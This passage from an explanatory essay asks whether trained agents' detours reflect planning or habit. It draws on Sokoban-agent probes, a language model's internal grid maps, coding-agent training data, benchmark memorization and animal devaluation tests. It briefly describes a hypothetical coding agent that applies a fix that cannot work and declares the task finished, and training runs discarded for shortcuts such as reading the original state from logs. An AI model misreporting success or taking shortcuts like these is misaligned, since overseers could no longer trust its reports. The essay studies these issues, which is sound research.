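The agent also changed routes that would not work. In one level, it first planned to push a box down a corridor to a nearby target. The box would have blocked the corridor, and the agent could not have got behind it to push it sideways. Over the next few ticks, the arrows in the corridor disappeared and a longer route to a target replaced them. In other levels, the agent first planned to push two boxes to the same target, then sent one elsewhere.

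Bush and colleagues also ran a test very close to a blocked-path test. In five hand-made levels, they waited until the agent had taken its first step and then added a wall across its planned route for a box. Each time, the old route faded from the decoded plan and a new one formed around the wall. They also removed a wall to open a shorter route. The agent switched to the shorter route in three of five examples and kept its old plan in the other two. They suggest that the agent may treat some routes as finished and stop looking for better ones. These examples are selected illustrations, and the team reports no success rate for them.

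As with the blocked Procgen maze, adding the wall produced another ordinary level. But this agent carries its plan over from one step to the next, so it had to abandon a plan that had been good until the wall appeared. Walls never appeared in the middle of a level during training. The probes showed the old route disappearing and the new one forming, which an onlooker could not have seen from the box's movement alone.

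### Steering the agent by editing its plan

A decoded plan might play no part in choosing moves. To test this, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short path or a long one. Without intervention, it took the short path. They edited its memory, adding the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short path and the pattern for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long one. The agent solved the level by the long path in 90 to 99 percent of trials, depending on which layer of the network they edited. Adding random patterns of similar size succeeded about 30 percent of the time.

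In another 200 levels, the edits were meant to make the agent push a box by a longer route. They worked in 56 percent of trials when made in the first layer, 73 percent in the second and 81 percent in the third. Random edits worked in 32, 31 and 4 percent. The agent's decoded plan also changed, so the edits did more than alter its next step. This is much stronger evidence than a successful detour, because the researchers changed only the plan, not the board.

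### How a blocked route gives way to another

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, took apart an agent with the same design to find out how it builds its plans. They trained no probes for this. They found that individual channels in the network's memory already represent future moves. Each channel holds one number per square, and a high number in a "box right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will go right. From the network's weights, they pieced together the following process:

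1. When the network sees the board, it sets positive values next to boxes and targets.
2. At each tick, its weights spread these values to neighbouring squares, forward from boxes and backward from targets. The weights for continuing straight are larger than those for turning, so the network tries straight routes first.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The weights that extend a route also carry these negative values back along it, which weakens the route from the blocked end.
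4. Where several directions compete for the same square, the strongest suppresses the others.

For example, in one level on a larger board, a route growing backward from the target reached a fork where it could continue straight or turn. It continued straight because the weights for going straight are larger, then met a wall, turned, and met another wall. Negative values spread back to the fork and weakened the straight option. The turn gained strength, and the new branch grew until it met the route coming from the box.

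When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the values at the second wall to be positive, the network never backed out of the dead end, and its plan ran straight through the wall. They repeated this kind of edit on levels from a standard collection, at moments when part of a plan was collapsing next to a negative value. The edit kept the neighbouring part of the plan from weakening in 85 percent of cases in channels for moves more than about ten steps ahead, and in 49 percent of cases in channels for more immediate moves. They think the second figure is lower because negative values have other uses in those channels, such as settling competition between directions.

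Like the planning agent in the small maze, the Sokoban agent changes its preferences in one place when a path is blocked somewhere else, without first having to walk to the block and fail. Its detours are therefore a good example of computed detours, although the agent learned the procedure for computing them from hundreds of thousands of training levels.

The network doesn't always choose the shortest route. It has no explicit measure of a route's length, and usually finds short routes because they connect sooner. In one test, Taufeeque and colleagues started it with two partly built routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares short of the target, and it chose the longer one. It also fails on some very large boards, because the values fade as a route grows. Scaling up the weights that maintain and extend routes allowed it to solve some of these boards, so, as with the taxi network,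 the failure did not mean that the ability was missing.

Taufeeque and colleagues found similar structures in four other networks that they trained separately. All played only Sokoban and had the same architecture, whose layered grids suit this way of planning unusually well. Other kinds of network may solve the problem differently.

### What extra thinking time can reveal

Researchers can also look for planning from the outside by giving an agent more time to compute. Bush and colleagues made an agent stand still for the first five steps of a level, which gave its network 15 extra ticks of computation. Over those ticks, the plans decoded from the network predicted the agent's later actions increasingly well. Taufeeque and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents of this type solved 4.7 percent more levels when the network processed the opening position ten times before the agent moved.

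A lookup table could not benefit from waiting, because the board stays the same while the agent waits and a table always returns the same output for the same board. The robot hand also improved with time, but it was gathering new information about the cube through its movements. The waiting Sokoban agent receives no new information, so any improvement has to come from further processing of what it has already seen.

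Bush and colleagues designed a set of levels to test this more precisely. The agent starts next to a box at the mouth of a corridor, with a target right behind the box. Another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto the nearby target seals the corridor, though it looks like progress. The agent solved at least half of the levels without extra time when the corridors were 2 squares long, but needed three extra steps to do so when they were 14 squares long. In the longest corridors, the decoded plan grew backward from the far end, and the agent changed its planned first push once the plan reached the entrance.

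A longer corridor should take more time if the network extends its plan a few squares per tick, but it could also take more time if the network is only recognizing a familiar type of level, because most information in a network of this kind travels only a short distance per tick and the relevant parts may be far apart. The maze-solving network that approximated dead-end filling also needed more repetitions for larger mazes, although it couldn't choose between two open routes. Benefiting from extra time is good evidence that an agent computes something about its current situation, but showing that the Sokoban agent computed routes required the decoded plans.

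The corridor levels also show that a planning agent can fail a detour test because it acts too soon. An experimenter who blocks a path and demands an immediate response could mistake a slow planner for an agent with fixed habits.

### Looking for a map in a language model

Language models are harder to examine. Arghal and colleagues, who found that GPT-OSS-20B takes detours for useless keys, also looked for a map of the grid inside the model by training probes to classify each square as the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. Simple linear probes, like those used on the Sokoban agent, were right only 39 percent of the time on 11-by-11 grids. A small neural network used as a probe reached 76 percent.

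The resulting maps were blurred. The probe's best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were off by less than two squares on average, but it did poorly on walls. This is a serious gap for studying detours, because finding a way around a wall requires knowing where it is. The model may still have that information, since it can refer back to the full grid in its prompt. It also reasons in writing before each move, and may do some of its route-finding there.

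Arghal and colleagues then tested whether the model's moves made sense on the decoded maps. About 83 percent of its moves were the best available on those maps, as were 58 percent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid. They infer that many of the mistakes came from the model's imprecise picture of the grid rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

It is plausible that the model's mistakes were sensible moves on an inaccurate internal map, but the evidence is thin. If the decoded maps captured what the model believed, they should have predicted its moves better than the real grid did, but they did slightly worse. The researchers suggest that picking a single most likely square for the agent and the goal discards too much of the model's uncertainty. Chance also plays a part. In open areas, two of the four directions are often equally good, so shifting the goal by a square or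 two can easily make a wrong move look right. Consistent with this, decoded maps accounted for the most mistakes (88 percent) in grids with few walls and the fewest (37 percent) in mazes without loops.

The researchers also tried to decode the model's next ten moves. Their probes predicted the next move correctly 66 percent of the time after the model had finished its written reasoning, and 42 percent of the time before it began. For longer sequences, activity from before the reasoning was more informative, but the probes still predicted the first five moves correctly in only 7 percent of cases. Random guessing would be right about 0.1 percent of the time, and repeating the first move would do better than random guessing because routes often continue in a straight line. If the model forms a plan before it starts to reason, the probes recovered only a rough version of it.

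### What a probe can miss

Probes can find information that a network contains but does not use. In the shortest-path taxi network, Beckmann and colleagues found that a trained probe read the taxi's position correctly 92 percent of the time, versus 54 percent for their own method of comparing average patterns. But when they used each method to teleport the taxi, the probe's patterns worked less often, in 21 percent of trials versus 36 percent for the averages.

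Taufeeque and colleagues similarly found that probes in a Sokoban agent also pick up channels that merely correlate with the plan. Edits based on probes for the agent's own movements changed its next move as intended in 21 percent of cases, compared with 53 percent for edits to the channels they had identified.

A failed edit can also be misleading. Beckmann and colleagues followed a smaller taxi network through training and found that probes' accuracy at reading its street connections rose from 72 to 83 percent, while the success rate of their test, which inserted an intersection and a move, fell from 59 to 32 percent. The researchers suspect that the network had come to rely more on its record of recent positions, which the test did not provide.

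This matters for interpreting the language model, because Arghal and colleagues could not steer it by changing its activity where their probes had found the map. They replaced parts of its activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing a single layer's activity at those places had no effect on the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced every layer's activity at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the model's answer. The model may keep the map it uses somewhere else, or spread it over many layers.

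## Standard workarounds in the training data of coding agents

It is hard to read a language model's plans from its internal activity, so its training data is often a better guide to where its detours come from. This is especially true of a *coding agent*, a language-model agent that reads and edits files and runs commands in a terminal. The obstacles it meets are mostly ones that programmers have often met before, such as a missing package, a download server that doesn't respond or a program that won't build. Most of these have a *standard workaround*, a fix that appears repeatedly in public text and in recordings of earlier agents.

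### Fixes in public text

A language model first trains on a huge amount of text, including code. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) notes that code from the code-sharing site GitHub features prominently in the training data of LLaMA, PaLM and Codex. GitHub also hosts issue threads, where users paste in an error message and others reply with possible fixes, as they do on question-and-answer sites. Published build logs show the command that failed and, once someone has repaired the project, the command that worked.

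Outsiders mostly can't search the training data of coding agents, so they can't count how often a given fix appears in it. But some models can reproduce bug reports, fixes and release notes word for word from memory, so their training data very probably included a lot of this material.

### Trajectories that passed the tests

Developers then train the model on trajectories of agents doing software work. They usually have a strong model attempt many tasks that come with automatic tests, keep the attempts that pass, and train another model to imitate them.

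In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) made coding tasks by breaking working software. They took 128 popular Python projects, introduced bugs, and kept each bug that made at least one test fail. Some bugs came from a language model that rewrote functions, others from a program that removed a loop or changed an operator. This gave them 50,137 tasks. A strong model made 17,906 attempts at 8,686 of the tasks and succeeded in 36 percent of them. They kept 5,016 of these successes, with at most three per task because too many easy successes made the trained model worse. Training on these raised a smaller model's success rate on a standard benchmark from about 7 to 40 percent.

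Yang and colleagues also list two earlier collections, SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym. Newer ones are often much larger. In *Open-SWE-Traces*, Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues (2026) released more than 200,000 trajectories based on real pull requests, which are code changes that programmers proposed on GitHub. *SWE-Critix* (2026) describes another open collection, CoderForge-Preview, which also includes failed attempts. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) introduces RepoFactory, whose tasks require an agent to rebuild large parts of a project.

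| Collection | Tasks or their sources | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 2,438 tasks from 11 projects | 491 |
| R2E-Gym | 8,135 tasks, with a subset of 4,600 from 10 projects | 3,300 |
| SWE-smith | 50,137 tasks from 128 projects | 5,016 |
| Open-SWE-Traces | 20,000 pull requests | 207,489 |
| CoderForge-Preview | 51,000 issues from 1,655 projects | 258,000, of which 155,000 passed |
| RepoFactory | 10,159 tasks | 10,947 |

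For the three older collections, the last column gives the number of trajectories used to train one model. Other developers can generate more from the same tasks.

### Obstacles that developers create on purpose

The tasks in SWE-smith start from a project that Yang and colleagues have already installed, so the agent mainly has to repair code. In *CLI-Gym*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) focus on the software around the code. They told an agent to damage working installations of 29 Python projects until some tests failed. In one case, the agent overwrote part of two system libraries, so Python could no longer load some of its modules. The researchers saved the damaged installation, had a language model write a problem description from the test failures, and gave the result to other agents as a repair task.

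They produced 1,655 tasks this way and collected 417 successful repairs. They discarded 126 that took fewer than 20 steps or used a shortcut, such as reading the original state from old logs. The remaining 291 trajectories include fixes for missing dependencies, bad configurations and damaged system files.

The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a much larger effort. The model's developers built over 100,000 test environments in 12 programming languages. An agent writes the installation script for each project and can look up "recipes" that worked for earlier ones, so it has a library of standard workarounds outside its weights. The developers first fix most installation problems so that the coding model can concentrate on the code. They then put some obstacles back, including missing or mismatched packages, commands that fail temporarily, cut-off output and cluttered logs.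 They want the model to keep looking for the cause after a command fails.

KAT-Coder's developers removed packages during training, so an experimenter who removes one to see how the model responds is repeating a training condition. This resembles domain randomization for robots, where an experimenter who locks a robot's knee may be repeating a fault from the simulator.

Coding agents also train by reinforcement learning in *containers*, isolated software environments that a developer can reset after each attempt. The agent tries a task many times, and tests determine its reward. If it happens to find a way around a broken download, it may learn to repeat that workaround even if no person ever demonstrated it. Developers can also build new containers from recorded trajectories. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) replays the file operations in a trajectory to rebuild the workspace as it was before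 the agent changed it, so an obstacle that one agent met during a task can become part of another agent's training.

### Learning from tasks that every attempt failed

If developers keep only successful trajectories, a task that the strong model never solves contributes nothing to training. Lv, E and colleagues (2026), in *FailForge*, found a way to use some of these tasks. They ran a strong model, the teacher, five times on each of 2,401 tasks from SWE-Gym. It failed all five times on 832 of them, which they processed as follows:

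1. An agent reads the failed attempts, the test results and the correct fix, and works out what went wrong.
2. It writes a "skill", a general procedure for investigating problems of this sort. One such procedure might be to check every place that uses a name before changing it.
3. A separate model rejects the skill if someone could reconstruct the correct fix from it.
4. The teacher tries the task five more times with the skill in its instructions.
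5. If any of these attempts pass the tests, the researchers keep the first one that does, delete the skill from its recording and add the trajectory to the training data.

With a skill, the teacher now solved 218 of the 832 tasks, while five more attempts without one would have solved only 119. Adding the 218 trajectories to the training data raised a small model's success rate on the benchmark from 59.6 to 66.2 percent. Hints about the particular bug helped the teacher solve 352 tasks, but the model trained on those trajectories reached only 63.8 percent.

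The skills seem to have been fairly general. When the researchers gave the teacher a skill written for a different task in the same project, it solved 59 percent as many tasks as with the matching skill. With hints, the figure was 21 percent. However, the check for leaked fixes missed about a fifth of the skills that human judges thought gave too much away.

The small model therefore learns to get past obstacles that had stopped its teacher, and it doesn't need the instructions that helped the teacher. It learned in training to trace a fault through several files, like the robots that learned how to adapt to an unfamiliar body, and it may well apply this procedure to a new fault. Someone watching it could easily think that it had come up with the approach itself.

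### How an error message becomes a cue

When a model trains on recorded trajectories, the training algorithm raises the probability of each recorded action given everything that came before it. It minimizes the loss

L = −Σ log π(aₜ | x, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

where x is the task, a₁ to aₜ₋₁ are the agent's earlier actions, o₁ to oₜ₋₁ are the results, and the sum covers every action in every trajectory. If aₜ is a fix, the error message is usually the result just before it, oₜ₋₁.

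Suppose a strong model meets the same error message in 1,000 attempts. In 500 it applies a standard workaround, and 80 percent of these attempts go on to pass the tests. In the other 500 it just repeats the failed command, and 5 percent pass. The developers keep the 400 and 25 successful attempts. If nothing else in the recordings predicts which response comes next, a model that gives the workaround probability p has a loss at this step of

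−400 log p − 25 log(1 − p)

This is lowest when p = 400/425, or about 0.94. The model that imitates the strong model's successes will therefore use the workaround almost every time, even though the strong model used it half the time. This result doesn't depend on the new model representing why the command failed or what the agent was trying to achieve.

A learned fix can also be a template. After many examples in which "No module named X" is followed by an instruction to install X, a model can respond correctly to a package name it has never seen. This rule fails when the module and its package have different names. For example, the yaml module comes from the PyYAML package, and a model has to know that or look it up. A fluent response to a missing module may therefore combine a general rule with memorized exceptions.

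Whether the message alone triggers the fix depends on how varied the training was. A coding model could come to rely on an error message, just as agents in the cross-shaped grid could come to rely on the background colour. If the same message called for different fixes in different projects, the model would have to use other information to choose between them. Lin and colleagues trained models on sets of 100 repair trajectories and found that performance improved as the trajectories came from more projects. They didn't test whether the models relied less on particular messages, but greater variety would probably have that effect.

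### A refused package installation

Suppose a coding agent on a recent version of Debian Linux has to run a script that needs an extra Python package. It tries to install the package with pip, Python's usual installer, but gets an error because the operating system manages this copy of Python and changing it could break other programs. The agent then creates a *virtual environment*, a separate folder with its own packages, installs the package there and runs the script successfully.

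This fits James's description of a fixed end reached by varying means. But the fix is a standard workaround, and the agent may simply have recalled it. It may also have read it off the screen, because pip's refusal includes instructions for creating a virtual environment. An experimenter could make the following observations:

| Observation | What it suggests about recall and reasoning |
|---|---|
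| The agent creates the environment and the script runs. | Nothing, since either would lead to this. |
| The agent correctly explains why pip refused. | Very little, since tutorials and recorded trajectories often give this explanation along with the fix. |
| The agent does the same for a package released after its training. | Very little, since the fix is the same for every package. |
| The agent stops finding the fix when the experimenter rewords the message and removes the instructions. | The agent probably depended on the wording. |
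| The agent creates an environment even when this can't achieve the goal, and reports success. | The agent probably responded to the message without checking the fix against the goal. |
| A model trained without any examples of the fix still finds it, with the instructions removed. | The agent probably worked it out. |

For the second-to-last observation, the experimenter could give the agent a scheduled job that has to run with the system's Python. A virtual environment doesn't help because the job doesn't use it. If the agent creates one anyway and declares the task finished, it has applied the usual fix to a case it doesn't fit. If it installs Debian's version of the package instead, it has taken account of the goal, but a failure is more informative than this success because the fix is also well known and the agent's training may have included this very situation.

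The last observation would be the best evidence, but only someone who controls the training can make it. An agent's written reasoning is a poor substitute, because recorded trajectories often include the strong model's reasoning, which the new model also learns to imitate.

### What recovery rates measure

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 610 successful and 1,184 failed attempts by command-line agents at tasks such as installing software and configuring a system. The agents were built from seven models released in 2025. In 71 percent of the successful attempts, the agent made at least one error and recovered from it. If the trajectories that developers collect for training are similar, most of those that pass the final tests include a recovery, so selecting for passing trajectories keeps these recoveries in the training data.

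Visible signs of an error appeared about equally often in successful attempts (74 percent) and failed ones (72 percent). But before recovery became impossible, the agent responded to at least one such sign in 92 percent of successful attempts and 37 percent of failed ones. The latter two figures apparently cover only attempts that produced a sign.

Timing may explain part of this difference. The researchers judged in hindsight that failed attempts typically became unrecoverable around step 12, but the first visible sign of failure typically came around step 16. Many failing agents may therefore have had little to respond to while they could still recover. Even so, the difference is large, and acting on error messages plausibly helps agents succeed.

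These figures don't distinguish an agent that has memorized a fix for every common error message from one that works out the cause each time, because both would respond to nearly all of the messages and recover quickly. Training agents in environments with missing packages, as KAT-Coder's developers did, should raise the recovery rate whether the model learns to diagnose problems or just learns more fixes.

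Some of the failed attempts look like familiar responses used in the wrong place. Zhao and colleagues describe an agent that tried to create a folder with *sudo*, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, and got the message "sudo: not found". It concluded that it lacked permission. It then ran a command that first created the folder without sudo and, only if this worked, used sudo to add a user group. The same message came back, so the second step must have run and the folder now existed. But the agent decided that it couldn't create the folder and built everything somewhere else. Moving to another folder is a standard workaround for a lack of permission, which was not the problem here.

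*Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an agent that could not download the packages it needed to build the monitoring program Prometheus. It kept switching between reinstalling the programming language, changing proxy and checksum settings, extending time limits and clearing the cache, and never succeeded. Each of these fixes some download problems, but the agent apparently never established which problem it had. This case and the sudo case both look like recall, but an agent reasoning carefully from a false belief could make the same moves, and Zhao and colleagues classify the sudo case as a false assumption.

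Recovery can come from outside the agent. *Wink* (Nanda, Maddila and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that watches coding agents and inserts advice when one gets stuck in a loop, misuses a tool or departs from its instructions. A language model judged that the agent recovered in 91 percent of the 5,194 cases with a single piece of advice. The programmers using the agents can't see the advice, so to them the agent appears to have corrected itself. The paper doesn't directly compare this rate with the recovery rate of similar agents that received no advice, some of which would presumably have recovered anyway.

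### Remembering benchmark solutions

The best evidence of memorization in coding agents comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports from 12 public Python projects. The agent gets one report and the project's code, and has to fix the bug.

Liang and colleagues gave models only the report and the project's name, and asked which file needed changing. The best result was 76 percent correct, compared with 53 percent on reports from seven other popular projects, including NumPy and PyTorch. Those projects were probably in the training data too, so the difference suggests that the models were especially familiar with the benchmark or its projects. The 53 percent also shows how far a model can get with general knowledge of a famous project or a good guess from the wording of a report.

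OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives more direct evidence. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark's tasks. All three could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem description for some tasks. One needed only a task's ID to do this, and another quoted a programmer's comment word for word. In a separate case, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the bug report didn't clearly ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the project had introduced this setting.

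OpenAI stopped using the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro, on which no model had reproduced a complete fix. It withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30 percent of the newer benchmark's tasks were broken. Some tests check for details that an agent could not reasonably infer from the description. An agent that passes one of these tests may have remembered the answer.

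In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much agents depend on familiarity with a project. They renamed its files and functions, reordered and rewrote some of its code, and reworded the bug report, without changing what the software does. Success rates on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points across four models. The agents also took many more steps, and for the two models analysed in detail, over 80 percent of the extra steps went into searching and exploring the project.

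To check that the changes had not just made the tasks harder, the researchers gave one model 110 tasks created after its release. It solved 19 of them (17.27 percent) both with and without the changes. This supports the memory explanation only modestly, because the model had lost about a quarter of its successes on the older tasks, and a similar loss here would be only four or five tasks.

In one example, an agent fixed a bug in the original project in 37 steps. In a version disguised by renaming, it took 217 steps to reach the same fix. The agent could no longer rely on knowing where to look, so it searched until it found the right place. An agent can therefore use what it remembers about a project and still be able to solve the problem when that memory doesn't help.

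### Why recalled workarounds are harder to detect

These methods work because a benchmark solution is specific to one bug in one project, so a model that quotes a programmer's comment exactly has almost certainly seen it. But the command that creates a virtual environment is a few words long, and an agent that worked out the fix by reasoning would type much the same command as one that remembered it.

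New tasks don't solve this problem. A model can't have memorized the solution to a bug that appeared after its training, but the error messages that come up along the way may be many years old. Disguising the project doesn't help either. Chen and colleagues deliberately left the names of outside packages and Python's built-in functions unchanged, so a message about a missing outside package would look the same. A model could depend heavily on remembered workarounds and still do equally well on the original and disguised versions of new tasks.

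Researchers have looked harder for remembered solutions than for remembered workarounds, partly because remembered solutions make benchmark scores misleading. Developers usually want a coding agent to use remembered workarounds, as experienced programmers do.

None of the studies described here traces a particular workaround to the examples that taught it. To do that, researchers would have to find those examples, retrain the model without them, and see whether it still found the workaround. Lin and colleagues ran a related test by adding examples: training a model on only their 291 repair trajectories raised its success rate on a set of command-line tasks from 10.3 to 32.4 percent. When they combined these with ordinary coding trajectories, the model improved by more than 20 percentage points in system administration and debugging, but games and scientific computing remained difficult. A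 few hundred recorded repairs can therefore make an agent much better at getting around obstacles, although these results don't show which repairs it recalls and which it works out.

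## Whether choosing among learned alternatives is still goal-directed

An agent that recalls a workaround may still be using it to reach a goal. Someone who is locked out and fetches the spare key from under a flowerpot is trying to get in, even though they aren't inventing anything. Whether the agent's detour is goal-directed depends on why the agent picks it from those it remembers. In one well-known robot, the reason is clear because its designers programmed the choice.

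### A robot that searches a library of gaits

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, gave a six-legged robot a library of ways to walk. Before the robot was damaged, a program simulated millions of gaits and sorted them by the share of time each leg touched the ground. It divided that share into five levels per leg, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. The program kept the fastest gait it found for each combination, about 13,000 in all.

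The researchers then shortened one of the real robot's legs, cut the power to one, or removed one or two completely. The robot had no way to diagnose the damage. When its speed dropped, it did the following:

1. It picked a gait from the library that promised to be fast, with some preference for kinds it had not yet tried.
2. It walked with this gait and measured its speed.
3. It corrected the predicted speed of that gait and of similar ones.
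4. It stopped if the measured speed was more than 90 percent of the best speed it still predicted for any gait. Otherwise it tried another.

Adapting to the damage typically took about a minute and eight attempts. Median speeds afterwards were between 0.17 and 0.24 metres per second, depending on the damage, while a standard hand-designed gait reached about 0.04. In one run with the middle left leg missing, many of the gaits that still worked hardly used that leg.

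Every one of these recoveries was in the robot's stored library of gaits before the damage, and the robot needed that library. A similar algorithm that searched the 36 numbers defining a gait directly, without the library, found nothing that worked. But the robot kept a gait only if it was fast enough when tried. A robot with a table listing one gait for each kind of damage might walk in exactly the same way, but it would keep using the listed gait even if that gait didn't move it forward.

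Choosing among stored gaits doesn't make the robot any less goal-directed than inventing them would. Its goal is still modest. Its designers chose speed as the measure and wrote the search procedure, and someone could fairly object that it pursues speed only as a thermostat pursues a temperature. With a trained network, nobody can read the selection rule off the program, so experimenters need to test for it from outside.

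### Changing what the end is worth

Psychologists have such a test for animals, called *outcome devaluation*, which makes the reward less attractive without changing the route to it. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food for free. They then taught some rats to dislike the food from the lever and others to dislike the free food. Adams and Dickinson did this with injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, according to Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*.

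Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered anything. Those that disliked the lever's food pressed less. In later tests, the two aversions were about equally strong, so illness alone doesn't explain the difference.

It matters that the lever delivered no food in the test. Otherwise, the rats could have learned on the spot that pressing now led to something unpleasant. Instead, they had to combine two facts they had learned separately, that the lever produces this food and that this food is now disgusting. A planning agent does this by calculating the value of pressing from its possible outcomes:

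Q(press) = Σ P(outcome | press) V(outcome)

The illness lowers V for one food, so for a goal-directed agent, Q(press) falls immediately. A habitual agent keeps pressing because it stores only the number Q(press), with no record of which food it came from. In the small maze, the barrier changed P instead. Psychologists also have a test that changes P. As *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes it, they start giving the animal the reward whether or not it acts, and see whether it acts less.

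Failing a devaluation test is not clear evidence of habit. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* credits Adams with discovering that rats keep pressing for the devalued food after a lot of extra practice. But *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* points out that in many studies, actions remained sensitive to the outcome's value even after extensive training.

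An animal may also fail because it hasn't found out that the reward has changed. Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for a sugar solution. After a single injection, the rats did less of the second action but just as much of the first. In another experiment, rats that tasted the sugar again after the injection also did less of the first action. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that weak devaluation can make goal-directed actions look like habits in experiments with people.

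### Habits that pass for planning

Many researchers now use a "two-step task" instead, because it gives them a long series of choices to analyse. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) simulates several kinds of agent on a simplified version. In each trial, the agent chooses A or B. Choosing A leads to place *a* 80 percent of the time and to place *b* otherwise, and choosing B reverses these odds. One place gives a reward 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and these reward rates swap every 50 trials.

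Suppose an agent chooses A, happens to land in *b*, and gets a reward. A simple habit learner credits A and chooses it again. A planner switches to B, because B usually leads to *b*, which now looks better. Researchers have treated this kind of switch as a sign of planning.

Akam and colleagues showed that a habit can produce the same switch if the agent's state includes where it ended up last time and whether it got a reward. There are then only four states, and ordinary trial and error teaches the agent one response to each:

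| Last trial | Next choice |
|---|---|
| Reward in *a* | A |
| No reward in *a* | B |
| Reward in *b* | B |
| No reward in *b* | A |

This agent never predicts where A or B will lead, but it still switches as a planner does and can earn more reward than the simpler habit learners. A careful experimenter could distinguish it from a planner because its choices depend only on the last trial, while a planner's depend on several.

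Another of Akam and colleagues' agents was much harder to distinguish from the planner. It kept a running estimate of which place was currently better and had a fixed response for each case. It earned about as much reward as the planner and behaved very similarly. They could tell the two apart by fitting statistical models to 10 sessions of 10,000 simulated trials each, but real experiments usually provide far less data.

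One suggestion is to sometimes reverse where A and B usually lead, which would break the four-entry table. The version of the task in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* includes such reversals, with a cue. But if a signal always showed which arrangement was in force, an eight-entry table would be enough, and a well-practiced subject could learn it. Devaluing the reward would be a better test of these agents. Their fixed responses ignore the reward's current value, so the agents would keep collecting a reward they no longer had any use for.

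### Pigeons, a box and a banana

An animal can also combine learned actions into a solution it has never practised. In 1917, the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler reported that a chimpanzee failed to reach a hanging banana, paced for several minutes, then suddenly moved a box toward it and jumped from the box. He took such sudden solutions as evidence of insight.

Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues (1984), in *'Insight' in the pigeon*, recreated the problem with pigeons and controlled what each bird had learned. Some birds learned to push a box toward a green spot with no banana present and, in separate training, to climb onto a fixed box and peck a toy banana above it. These birds also learned that jumping and flying at the banana didn't work. In the test, the banana hung out of reach, the box stood elsewhere, and there was no green spot.

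The first three birds looked back and forth between the banana and the box, then began to push the box toward the banana. They stopped underneath it, climbed up and pecked. Birds with gaps in their training did much worse:

- Two birds that had not learned to climb only stretched toward the banana.
- Two that had not learned to push left the box where it was.
- Two that had learned to push, but not toward a target, pushed the box around apparently aimlessly. One of them reached the banana after more than 14 minutes.

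Epstein and colleagues explain the birds' success without assuming that the birds had a plan. Pecking the banana had earned the birds food, so they could come to push the box toward the banana as they had toward the green spot. Once the box was under the banana, the birds were in the situation where they had learned to climb. In Epstein (1987), *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon*, a bird combined four separately trained actions, including opening a door to reach the box.

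But the birds might still have understood what the box was for. To find out, Cook and Fowler (2013), in *"Insight" in pigeons*, first reproduced the original result and then offered two birds a choice of boxes. One had a flat top, and the other had a funnel sticking out that prevented a bird from standing on it. The birds had learned to push both.

One bird, which had earlier solved the problem with a single box, pushed both boxes and never reached the banana. The other reached it in all three tests, but in one test it moved the useless box much farther than the useful one. With only the useful box present, it reached the banana in just 24 seconds. It could also tell the boxes apart, since it quickly learned to push only one of them for food. Two birds are a very small sample, but their behaviour fits Epstein and colleagues' explanation better than the idea that they understood what the box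 could do.

*Pigeons, portals, and Pacman* (Rodrigues, Kirkman and colleagues, 2026) describes a video-game version that is close to a blocked-path test. Pigeons pecked a touchscreen to steer a figure, and learned to move it around barriers to a banana and, separately, through portals to a green dot. Only three of the eight birds completed the training. The first time a barrier cut off the banana and a portal was the only way through, all three solved the puzzle with few wrong moves.

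In another puzzle, the birds could reach the banana without using a portal. One bird kept going through the portals for four and a half minutes before it headed for the banana. The other two avoided the portals on their first attempt but got stuck going through them repeatedly on their second, although their training had included portals they needed to ignore. Their behavior resembles that of the language model that fetched a key when there was no door to open.

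An agent can use a memorized detour in pursuit of a goal. The gait-library robot used old gaits, but it kept one only if it worked. An agent can also put together a new detour without choosing the steps for what they achieve. The pigeons in the two-box test produced a new solution, but they readily pushed a box that couldn't help them.

### Keep the block, move the goal

Experimenters can adapt the devaluation test to trained agents. They block the usual route and wait until the agent reliably takes a detour. Then they leave the block in place and move the goal so that the detour no longer leads to it. An agent that was taking the detour to reach the goal should stop using the detour. If the block itself triggers the detour, the agent will keep taking it.

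The same test works for a coding agent. Suppose it needs a package to draw a chart, and the installation fails. Before the agent responds, the user adds that a plain table of numbers will do. An agent trying to give the user what they need can now skip the package. If it sets up a virtual environment and installs the package anyway, it is probably responding to the error message. The experimenter must check that the agent has taken in the new request, because otherwise the agent may fail the test for the same reason as the rats that had not tasted the sugar again.

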